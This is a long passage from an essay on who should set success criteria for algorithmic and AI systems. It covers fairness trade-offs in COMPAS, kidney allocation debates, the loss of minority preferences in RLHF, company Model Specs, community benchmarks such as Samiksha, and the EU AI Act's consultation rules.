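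These burdens are a reason to pay participants, warn them about upsetting material and let them stop at any point without losing their pay. They are also a reason to ask more of fewer people, and give them real authority, rather than ask many people for comments that nobody will use.

### Whether a few people should be able to block a system

A veto would give each harmed group the power to refuse, but it would also protect the existing system, which may be worse. Suppose caseworkers wrongly investigate 500 people a year, and a new detector would reduce this to 200. Fifty of the 200 are self-employed people whom the caseworkers would have left alone. If self-employed claimants vetoed the detector, those 50 would avoid investigation, but 350 other people would be wrongly investigated whom the detector would have spared.

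When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to raise false alarms about women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that stopping was also a decision, and that it restored a biased process. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said her group had always said this. She and other advocates wanted the city to work on other problems, such as benefits that didn't keep up with the cost of living. Rejecting Smart Check didn't solve those problems either. The council could at best block a project, but it had no power to put a better one on the agenda.

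The objection is weaker when a system would violate someone's basic rights. If a detector read claimants' private messages, sparing 350 people an investigation wouldn't be enough to justify it. Most legal systems let a single person go to court to stop a practice that violates her rights, however many others benefit from it. But a judge decides whether she is right, so she can't block the practice just by objecting.

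Union power had a similar limit. Workers lost wages while they were on strike over a new machine, so they had a reason to save strikes for what mattered most. A group that loses nothing by using its veto has no such reason to hold back, and it could threaten a veto on one issue to win concessions on another.

A harmed group can have more than an advisory role without having a veto. It could have the power to delay a system for six months while an independent reviewer examines its objection. An elected council could need a two-thirds majority to overrule it. Or a system could require fresh approval every year, so that a mistaken approval isn't permanent. Delay does little harm when the present system works tolerably well, but it does serious harm when people are dying on a waiting list, so the same rule won't suit both police cameras and a score that ranks patients for liver transplants.

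Sometimes people can refuse for themselves without deciding for anyone else. The clinic could let any patient ask for a slot that isn't double-booked, perhaps in return for accepting a later date. A few such requests would hardly affect the tool. If most patients made one, the clinic would have to stop double-booking, even if no group had a veto.

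## Setting one score when affected groups disagree

Giving every affected group real power over a score doesn't settle what the score should be. The groups may be competing for the same donor livers or appointments. They may also want different kinds of fairness, each reasonable, and no single score can provide them all.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants likely to reoffend, and the tool assesses 100 people from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, it catches 80% of the people who go on to reoffend, and 80% of its flags are right. But 50 people in group A reoffend, compared with 20 in group B.

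| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |

By two sensible measures the tool works equally well for both groups, yet it wrongly flags non-reoffenders in group A at four times the rate in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that explains the gap. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches. The share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags is then:

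*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

Both *v* and *c* are 0.8 in each group, but *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The fourfold gap comes from the groups' different reoffending rates, whatever the designer intended.

The designer could cut group A's false-alarm rate to 5% and keep 80% of that group's flags correct, but the tool would then catch only 10 of the group's 50 reoffenders. Or the designer could let group B's false-alarm rate rise to 20%, but then half of the flags in group B would be wrong.

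Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that estimate probabilities. They consider three conditions. The first is that a score of 30% means that 30% of the people who get it reoffend, whichever group they belong to. The second is that people who don't reoffend get the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who do reoffend also get the same average score in each group. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close only if one of these is nearly true. The proof covers any way of assigning risk scores, so a court would face the same problem if a judge assigned them instead of software.

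### What defendants and courts wanted from COMPAS

The dispute over COMPAS was a conflict of this kind. ProPublica pointed to the higher rate of false alarms among Black defendants, and Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool's high-risk flags were about equally reliable for Black and white defendants. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova studied the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those rates of reoffending, no tool with equally reliable flags could have had the same rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders for both groups.

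ProPublica's measure suits a defendant who won't reoffend and wants to know how likely the tool is to flag him anyway. A judge can't use that measure directly, because she doesn't know who will reoffend. She sees only the score, and needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, she has a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race. A victim of crime might care more about the reoffenders the tool misses.

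The best measure also depends on what the court does with a flag. If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, non-reoffenders will serve an average of 2.4 extra months in group A and 0.6 in group B. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help. If a flag brings drug treatment instead of prison, a false alarm does much less harm, and the people with the strongest complaint are those who needed treatment and weren't flagged. Changing the consequences of a flag may therefore help defendants more than changing the measure of fairness.

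Black defendants could also dispute the rates themselves, which are taken as given in the mathematics. COMPAS counts arrests, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing.

### Five rules for one clinic

When people disagree about a score, someone has to choose a rule for combining their views. Suppose a clinic's 100 patients all start equally well off, and the double-booking tool makes 90 of them better off by 1 unit each and the other 10 worse off by 6 units each.

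| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the average | 90 gained, 60 lost | Approve |
| Majority vote | 90 to 10 | Approve |
| Votes weighted by stake | 90 to 60 | Approve |
| Protect the worst-off | The worst-off patients fall from 0 to −6 | Reject |
| Set a floor: nobody may lose more than 3 | Ten patients lose 6 | Reject |

If everyone votes for their own interests, weighting votes by stake always gives the same result as averaging gains and losses, because each person's vote counts in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. Both rules would reject the tool if the ten lost more than 9 units each, while a simple majority would approve it however much they lost.

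Protecting the worst-off has the opposite fault. It would reject a tool that took a minute of one patient's time and saved 99 others an hour each. Setting a minimum score for each group allows small sacrifices, but somebody has to choose the minimum, and this tool would pass if it were 7.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the rules in between, Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's welfare together instead of adding it up, so that a large loss to one person counts for more than the same loss spread over many. Under this rule, the clinic's tool fails if every patient starts with 10 units but passes if they start with 20, because a loss of 6 counts for more when people are already worse off.

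A vote on which rule to use won't help if the patients know who will gain, because the ninety can see that a majority vote favours them. The patients might choose more impartially if they voted before anyone knew whom the tool would double-book. Each patient would then have a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 6, and a cautious patient might well refuse.

Before choosing a rule, the managers should look for a better plan. If every patient took the double-booked slot on one visit in ten, each would gain 9 units and lose 6 over ten visits, and the plan would pass all five rules if the managers applied them to the ten visits together. The real gain would be smaller, because two reliable patients would more often arrive for the same slot. The clinic could instead keep double-booking the same ten patients and give them first choice of other appointments. The other ninety gain 90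 units in total, which is enough to make up for the ten patients' loss of 60.

### How pooled training buries a minority

Companies that train chatbots combine the views of far more people, often without deliberately choosing a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

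Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, with no limit on how it can score answers, ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. Each answer's score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That is defensible for recipes but less so for advice on a disability, where a bland answer that most people accept may be useless to the few who need it.

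Comparisons also give little information about how much people care. If the clinic's patients compared having the tool with not having it, the results would look almost the same whether the ten lost 6 units each or 60, even though the tool would do far more harm than good if they lost 60.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much welfare the average user can lose this way. It defines distortion as the best average welfare a model could have given its users, divided by the average it does give them, so a distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. If people choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, no method that learns from one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5. The problem gets worse as people choose more consistently, because the choices of someone who always picks their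 favourite don't show how strongly they prefer it. As consistency increases, the worst-case distortion from ordinary training grows at least twice as fast as that from the best method. Typical losses may be much smaller than these worst cases.

The chatbot's behavior before training can shrink a minority's share further. In an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Suppose the chatbot already gives direct answers 90% of the time. According to *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), a standard form of training in effect multiplies the old probabilities by the raters' preferences. That gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for direct answers and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for answers with caveats, so the chatbot would now give direct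 answers 0.54 / 0.58 = 93% of the time. The share of answers with caveats would fall from 10% to 7%, even though the developers asked the people who prefer them for their views.

Experiments on keeping raters' disagreement in the training data have had mixed results. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used posts that three people had each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. A model trained on the majority's label agreed with a dissenting rater on only 29% of disputed posts, and training it on the full spread of labels raised this to just 31%. Any single label contradicts someone when raters disagree, and some of the dissenters may have misread the post. But on posts that raters had split between hateful and offensive, a model that learned each rater's judgements separately was less confident when it was wrong, averaging 50% compared with 71% for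 the model trained on the majority's label. A platform could use low confidence to pick out posts for a person to check.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result, based on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Models trained on every rating reduced toxic output by about 53% more than models trained on the majority's rating. Part of the benefit could have come from having more data, since taking a majority reduces several ratings to one. Less toxic output also doesn't prove that any particular minority got what it wanted.

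How serious it is to lose a minority's view depends on why developers ask people to rate answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who supply evidence that designers lack from raters who have some authority over how the model behaves. If raters supply evidence, losing a minority's view wastes information, which is the objection under the error reading. If they have authority, it also denies people a fair share of influence, and there may be a case for giving a small group more influence than its size alone would justify.

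One remedy is to train for the worst-off group instead of the average, as *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes. But in *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that this works poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, which is when it matters most. MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group, and a small group probably supplies too little data to train a good one. The 2025 paper's method also learns from what the groups have in common, and in tests it increased people's preference for the answers by up to 20%.

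Another remedy is to give different groups different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out that a method can serve the whole population well and still fail a group within it. Their method adapts its answers to each group, even when groups overlap, and they tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. With the best earlier method for the whole population, the worst-served group got 78% of the welfare that the best single mix of coffees would have given it (a distortion of 1.28). The new method raised that to 93% (a distortion of 1.08).

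People can each choose their own coffee, but patients on a waiting list have to be ranked by the same score. Personalized answers can also harm people who aren't users. A chatbot that adapted perfectly to the man searching for his former partner would be worse for her. Developers also have to name the groups in advance, so a group nobody thought of gets no guarantee.

### Sharing out kidneys in the United States

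Because everyone waiting for a kidney depends on the same list, Americans spent about ten years arguing over a single set of rules. In February 2007, hundreds of people, including surgeons, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors, met at a hotel in Dallas to consider a new score. David Robinson, who wrote a book about the debate, describes the meeting in *Voices in the Code*, a discussion published by Hendrix (2023).

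The score was called life years from transplant, or LYFT. Like the UK liver score, it measured the extra life a patient could expect from a transplant, and the aim was to get as many extra years as possible from the available kidneys. Younger patients usually gain more years, so the proposal would have raised the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties from 7% to 23% and cut the share going to people in their fifties by about half.

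Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, spoke against the new score, LYFT. He ran marathons and had looked after himself for decades, which had delayed his need for a transplant. He argued that LYFT would penalise him for this, since he would have had a much better chance of getting a kidney if his own had failed when he was younger. Others had a different reason to object, because LYFT would have favoured otherwise healthy patients, who tended to be richer and whiter.

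The planners dropped LYFT, partly because of objections like Grawe's. In 2011 they proposed a different plan, described in *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation*. The best 20% of kidneys would go to the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. For the other 80% of kidneys, patients within 15 years of the donor's age would have priority. Older patients would have kept roughly the same chance of a transplant but received older kidneys. The government objected that the plan broke the law against age discrimination, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020).

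The system adopted in 2014 was a compromise. It still matched the best kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, but for other kidneys it dropped age-matching and relied mainly on waiting time. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients whose doctors had been slow to list them. Robinson says transplant rates for different races then moved closer together. However, *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* suggests that middle-aged recipients may have borne a disproportionate share of the excess deaths that followed.

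Patients had real influence over the result, but only on the questions under discussion. Robinson found that the debate hardly mentioned geography, even though waiting times could differ by a factor of 20 between regions. The balance of interests among patients has also changed since then. People aged 55 or over made up 33% of kidney candidates in 1999 and 55% in 2021, according to *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*. If candidates voted today on how age should count, the older ones could outvote the younger.

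### The 431 people who ranked priorities

The transplant network, the OPTN, later began to design a points system for kidneys like the one it uses for lungs. From January to March 2022 it invited anyone to help set the priorities. Participants compared two imaginary patients at a time, such as one who could no longer have dialysis and one who had waited more than ten years, and said how much more priority one should get than the other. Overall, of the eight factors compared, participants ranked medical urgency first and living near the donor's hospital last.

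*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part. About 90% were professionals, including 65% who worked at transplant hospitals. Another 10%, or about 43 people, took part as patients, and 1% came from the general public or elsewhere. Most of the patient group had already received a transplant or were related to someone who had. Around 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, and they had more to lose from a bad score than a recipient whose new kidney was working.

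Patients were therefore poorly represented. Larkin warns that the overall ranking leans towards the views of hospital professionals, and also gives a version that weights six groups equally. That raises the patients' share from 10% to 17%, but professionals make up four of the six groups, so they still hold two-thirds of the weight. The four or so people from the general public get a sixth of the weight, and each counts about 65 times as much as a hospital professional.

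Better recruitment would have made the exercise fairer, but it wouldn't have produced agreement. Participants split over whether children or past kidney donors should come first. One hard-to-match patient wanted priority for such patients, while another participant thought people who had already had a transplant shouldn't count as hard to match.

The kidney committee used the exercise, along with focus groups that included patients, to choose weights for computer modelling, but it was never a binding vote. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) explains that in September 2023 the network's board told the committee to add new goals, such as reducing the number of donated kidneys that go unused. Work on the points system stopped in July 2025, according to a committee summary (OPTN, 2025).

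### What organisations owe the people who lose

Patients who lose under a fair rule aren't entitled to a transplant, but they should at least be able to find out that they lost, and why. They can't ask why their hospital turned down a kidney if they don't know that it did. Bioethics Today's *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making* argues that hospitals should tell patients about organs declined on their behalf, and that a patient's agreement to a general policy years earlier isn't enough.

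People who relied on the old rules have a further claim. One living donor in the 2022 exercise recalled being told that donors who later needed a kidney would go to the top of the list, and thought anything less would be bad faith. Under a new score, existing donors could keep that priority while future donors get different terms. Grawe's complaint was similar but weaker, because nobody had promised him that staying healthy would leave his chances unchanged.

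If a mistake harmed patients, the organisation should correct it for them as well as for future patients. For decades, doctors used equations that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed their place on the transplant list. A 2023 policy gave those patients back the waiting time they had lost. According to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, this led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings, though the rate has since begun to fall. An older patient who loses because the rules deliberately favour longer survival has no such claim, but she can fairly demand that someone answer her objection and review the rule later.

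Such reviews matter because the arguments continue. *Fixing a Mismatch* makes a new case for matching kidneys by age, and *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation* (Engen and Barletta, 2026) compares the current age limit for children's priority with a priority that would decrease gradually with age. A gradual decrease would help young adults who have been ill since childhood, but it would be harder to explain and to apply consistently.

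When a loss may be fatal, the score has to include the floor from the start, because a patient could die before a review in five years. The 2014 compromise came close to this. It directed some of the best kidneys to the patients likely to live longest, but left people in their fifties with roughly the same chance of a transplant as before.

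## Who should write the evaluation criteria

At present, the organisation that builds or buys an AI system usually writes the evaluation criteria, such as the floor in a transplant score or the rule that stops a chatbot from helping a man track down his former partner. Other people know things that this organisation doesn't, but they have their own interests, and some of them aren't accountable to anyone for the result.

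| Candidate | What they know best | What they stand to gain | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How the system works and how it fails in use | Sales, speed and fewer scandals | Customers, investors and regulators |
| Domain experts | Causes, and which mistakes are dangerous | Fees and professional standing | Employers and professional bodies |
| Standards bodies and regulators | The law, and what many companies can manage | Rules that work; for members from industry, cheap ones | Governments and courts, or their own employers |
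| A representative sample of the public | What most people will accept | Little, on most questions | Nobody |
| Harmed groups | How the harm happens and what it costs them | Protection, sometimes at others' expense | Their members, if they are organised |

Developers know the system best, but they also gain the most from a lenient standard. The people the system harms have good reason to want a strict standard, but they may not see how it would disadvantage everyone else.

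### Companies that write their own rules

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Developers who build products on its models give instructions within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The model is therefore meant to consider people outside these three groups, but they are not among those who direct it.

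OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. This makes the tests more important, because a written rule can't specify what good judgement is in a situation nobody foresaw.

OpenAI's staff write both the rules and many of the tests. In March 2026, OpenAI said that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Spec, that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that people from several departments approve the result. The company also released a set of test scenarios meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible. Outsiders can send criticism, and OpenAI says that many changes since 2024 began with such criticism.

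A developer sees some failures before any committee can, because they appear only when millions of people use a model. But it also has its own interests to protect. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. That goal often protects other people too, since a company that fears a scandal has a reason to stop its chatbot from coaching a stalker. It has less reason to prevent harms that nobody traces back to the chatbot.

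OpenAI also tries to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead of what its models already do. This keeps the Spec realistic, but a target the company expects to reach soon may be well below what a person at risk would ask for.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the October version of the Spec with the previous one, including how each treats people outside the conversation. The rules that only OpenAI can change now put more emphasis on preventing lawbreaking and the exposure of private information, and less on preventing physical harm. The instruction to control side effects moved to a level that users can override, though this may make little practical difference. Mowshowitz dislikes both changes. The woman hiding from her former partner might welcome the emphasis on private information, and OpenAI could see the need for it without having met her.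 But she could not stop OpenAI from reversing it.

Anthropic's staff likewise wrote the constitution that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026, after asking outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules. The difference matters for complaints, because a campaigner could much more easily prove that a chatbot broke a written rule by giving out an address than that it lacked good character.

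### Asking a thousand people

Both companies have also asked the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the popular ones into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained a model on it. On a test for social stereotypes, this model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, was an experiment, but Anthropic added one principle from it, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, which it released in 2024.

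OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) states that "no single person or institution" should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It reports a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80% and reports that participants came from more than 50 countries. It also reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. The participants could influence the Spec, but OpenAI decided which of their disagreements to act on.

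A survey like this is a good way to find out what most people want but a poor way to find out what a harmed group needs, and better recruitment wouldn't fix that. If a type of harm affects one person in 500, a random sample of 1,000 people will include two of them on average, and about one sample in seven will include none. A group that makes up 5% of the population will contribute about 50 people, so any estimate of the group's opinion will have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If all 50 rejected a rule that everyone else accepted, the survey would still show 95% agreement.

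The disability principle shows that members of the public sometimes look out for a minority they don't belong to. They could do so because everyone knows that disabled people face obstacles. If asked how a chatbot should handle a request to find an old acquaintance, far fewer people would consider that the acquaintance might be in hiding.

Ordinary test questions can miss such cases too. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 prompts in which goals conflicted, people could reasonably disagree, or the model lacked information it needed. Only 13.7% of the 364 replies from four models recognised the problem and handled it suitably. Some of the other replies looked cautious or factually precise and could have passed an ordinary test. The prompts were artificial, so the figure doesn't show how often models fail in normal use, but it suggests that someone has to look for the difficult cases deliberately.

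Random samples are better suited to rules that affect nearly everyone in a similar way, such as how a chatbot should discuss an election. No small group bears most of the harm if the chatbot is biased, and the developer's staff may well have unusual political views.

### Doctors' criteria and a community's criteria

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, which uses 5,000 conversations to test how well language models answer questions about health. OpenAI had 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries write criteria for marking the replies to each conversation and give each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A language model marks the replies against these criteria.

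Unlike most patients, doctors know which mistakes could kill someone. But a patient's concern, such as whether she can afford the recommended test, counts toward the score only if a doctor thinks of it. OpenAI also commissioned the benchmark, and its own model scored highest in the first results. That is a good reason for someone else to check the marking, though it doesn't show that the marking was unfair.

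Samiksha, an Indian project, started with organisations that work with patients. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes its first test, which Microsoft Research, CIP and Karya, a provider of paid data work, ran in the summer of 2025. The team interviewed five civil-society organisations about what people ask health chatbots and what makes an answer good, then paid 15 people to write 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

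Many of the questions were about families as much as medicine. One person asked what to do when the older women at home wanted babies breastfed straight after birth but hospital doctors prevented it. Another, who had diabetes and disliked taking tablets, asked how to manage without them. A medical exam would probably not include either question in that form.

The marking criteria kept less of what the organisations had said. The organisations wanted chatbots to ask for missing details before answering, to reassure people without giving orders, and to take account of a patient's family. The researchers condensed this into four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. None of the four mentions families, and each test consisted of one question and one reply, which left little room to ask for details first. Someone who saw only these criteria couldn't tell that community organisations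 had helped to write them.

The organisations also disagreed with one another. One favoured a reassuring answer even if it was slightly too optimistic, while another wanted all the facts with references. Condensing their advice into four broad criteria hid this disagreement without settling it.

A group of 23 people, 12 of whom had also written questions, then rated replies from three models. They also compared replies in pairs, using whatever standard they liked. In those comparisons, the raters preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o, one of two AI judges, preferred Sarvam-M. The AI judges' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with people's scores, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Some of the gap may come from disagreement among the human raters. Even so, a developer that relied on an AI judge here could have picked a different model from the one the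 raters liked best.

The raters found accuracy hard to judge, even when the researchers asked only for a general impression. Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts need a separate set of criteria for accuracy and safety. HealthBench's doctors could write these, and Samiksha's question writers could add situations that doctors might not think of.

Samiksha's participants weren't a harmed group either. All 15 question writers used chatbots regularly, none was older than 36, and 14 had been to university. They had more in common with most Indian patients than a software engineer in California would, but Samiksha didn't select them for having received bad advice from a chatbot.

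The project has since grown to more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and more than 100,000 human evaluations, according to CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. CIP illustrates the project's purpose with the example of a woman who tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the law on domestic violence. A reply informed by a helpline counsellor offers her a confidential number to call, and one informed by legal organisations explains that a protection order is different from sending him to jail.

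The better replies needed the woman's account of what she wanted, the counsellor's experience and the lawyers' knowledge. CIP states that this kind of evaluation "produces better outcomes", but it reports no outcomes for users. It mentions signs of interest from AI companies but doesn't name a model that any of them changed. Collective Constitutional AI was further removed from harmed groups, but it contributed one principle to a released model.

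### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to consider the people their AI systems affect, but not to consult them. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use most kinds of high-risk system, these organisations must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs. They must then notify a regulator of the results.

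The EU AI Act mentions consultation only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duties of its own. It suggests that organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of the groups likely to be affected. In 2023 the European Parliament had proposed requiring organisations to involve such representatives as far as possible and to allow six weeks for a response. Under the final text, Amsterdam could probably have assessed its welfare model, Smart Check, without speaking to the Participation Council.

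The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems until as late as December 2027.

Two other rules in the Act give people information but no say in the criteria. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in it.

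The Act leaves many technical details to European standards. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met the requirements it covers, so whoever writes the standard has a great deal of influence. A joint committee of two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes these standards. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and hold the votes. European consumer and trade union associations can take part and comment, but they can't vote.

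The Act calls for balanced representation, but taking part requires technical knowledge and a lot of time, and large companies can more easily pay for both. In 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies and about a tenth from civil society. Engineers from industry know what is feasible to test, but they shouldn't be the main people deciding how much risk the public has to accept. A technical standard can settle that question without open debate.

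US federal guidance used to go further than the European Act. In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies in memorandum M-24-10 to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that could affect people's rights, and to use what they heard when making decisions. Memorandum M-25-21 replaced it in April 2025. Agencies must now seek feedback, where appropriate, from "end users and the public".

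The change of wording matters because the end user of a fraud detector is usually a caseworker, not the claimant whose payments it can stop. Claimants are members of the public, but an agency could follow the new guidance by surveying only people who have never claimed a benefit. The 2025 memorandum still calls for ways to appeal against decisions in which AI played an important part.

### Dividing the work

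Different people could make the choices involved in setting a success criterion. Harmed groups could name the harms and set minimum protections. Experts could turn these into measures, public bodies could set the thresholds, and independent auditors could check the results. In CIP's example, women who have lived with violent husbands might say that a reply must not assume they want to press charges. Counsellors and lawyers could write test questions and marking criteria, a regulator could decide how many failures are too many, and an auditor could run the test.

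*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to turn people's concerns into things an evaluator can measure. A team interviews the people involved, groups their concerns, defines each one precisely, and lists evidence that would show whether it had come true. Some of that evidence can come from a model's answers, while some appears only when people use the system at work.

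Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method with a railway company that wants software to rank job applicants. One of their sample worries is whether the tool will shift legal liability onto front-line staff, which they classify under "accountability". Accountability is much broader than this worry, so an expert could write a good measure of it, such as whether the company records each decision, without finding out who gets blamed when a decision goes wrong. Three of the four sample worries are also about the company's own staff, so someone would need to raise the concerns of an applicant whom the tool unfairly ranks last.

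The people who name a harm should therefore see the measure before anyone uses it and have the chance to say it doesn't capture that harm. Officials in Amsterdam chose Smart Check's fairness measure themselves, even though that choice determined which group the model seemed to be biased against.

Minimum protections and thresholds also overlap, because somebody has to decide what test result is good enough to show that a protection is met. Suppose stalking victims require, as a minimum protection, that a chatbot never give a user a private person's home address. No test can prove that it never will. If the chatbot passes 3,000 realistic attempts without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident only that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

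A stricter setting also has a drawback. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a month to locate specific people, and 10,000 come from people who mean harm.

| Setting | Harmful requests that succeed | Innocent requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: refuses 99% of harmful requests and 5% of innocent ones | 100 | 49,500 |
| Stricter: refuses 99.9% of harmful requests and 20% of innocent ones | 10 | 198,000 |

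The stricter setting stops another 90 harmful requests and turns away another 148,500 people who may be looking for a lost brother or an old friend. A victims' group would probably choose the stricter setting, while a company worried about annoying its customers would probably choose the looser one. A public body is better placed to choose because it can hear both sides and has to defend its decision to courts and elected politicians. It should also publish the figures, because without them the threshold looks like a technical detail.

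Someone then has to ensure that the agreed protection survives the next update. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "participation ledger", a tamper-evident record that links what people contributed to what the developer changed. Suppose residents object that a city's image generator draws public squares without continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger records the objection, the terms on which the residents gave it, and the fix. It also stores a test of prompts and marking criteria that the developer reruns on every later version. If a new version fails, an authorised community representative can ask the organisation to pause that function. When their test catches a problem, residents can also earn credits, which the organisation may convert into pay.

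This would make it harder to forget a promise, as often happens. Mushkani looked for such records in the documents of four participatory city-planning projects. Only one stated the terms on which it paid people, and none fully documented how particular contributions led to particular changes. The projects may have done more than their documents show, but an outsider couldn't check.

No organisation has yet tried the ledger. Mushkani has shown only that software can store and check entries in the proposed format. The ledger isn't a legal instrument, so a pause binds an organisation only if it has agreed to pause or a contract requires it to. A detailed record of who complained could also help an official punish critics, so Mushkani would let people contribute under pseudonyms.

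*Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, concentrates on how organisations should involve people. More than 300 individuals and groups contributed to it. It calls for a purpose that participants share, a process they can trust, and a visible effect on decisions. It also recommends starting with the people a system affects most and working outwards. Migrants facing risk assessments at a border and residents of heavily policed neighbourhoods are among its examples of people whom AI affects heavily but who have little influence over it.

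Between 2023 and 2024, ECNL tried the framework with the messaging platform Discord, whose safety team was building models to detect abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. ECNL reports that joining at the design stage let it influence several products but left less to discuss, because the products didn't exist yet. This is ECNL's account of its own project, and it gives no figures on whether teenagers suffered less abuse.

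The framework still lets the organisation choose whom to invite, set the agenda and make the decision. It could improve how harmed groups name harms, but it doesn't provide the public threshold or the outside check. For those, a company needs a regulator it can't overrule and auditors it can't dismiss for finding faults.

### A chatbot with millions of users

Dividing the work is easiest for a system with one purpose and a known set of affected people, such as a transplant score, and much harder for a general chatbot. People ask a chatbot about tax, poisons, homework and their marriages, in dozens of languages, and a bad reply can harm someone who has never used it, so no company could consult every affected group about every rule.

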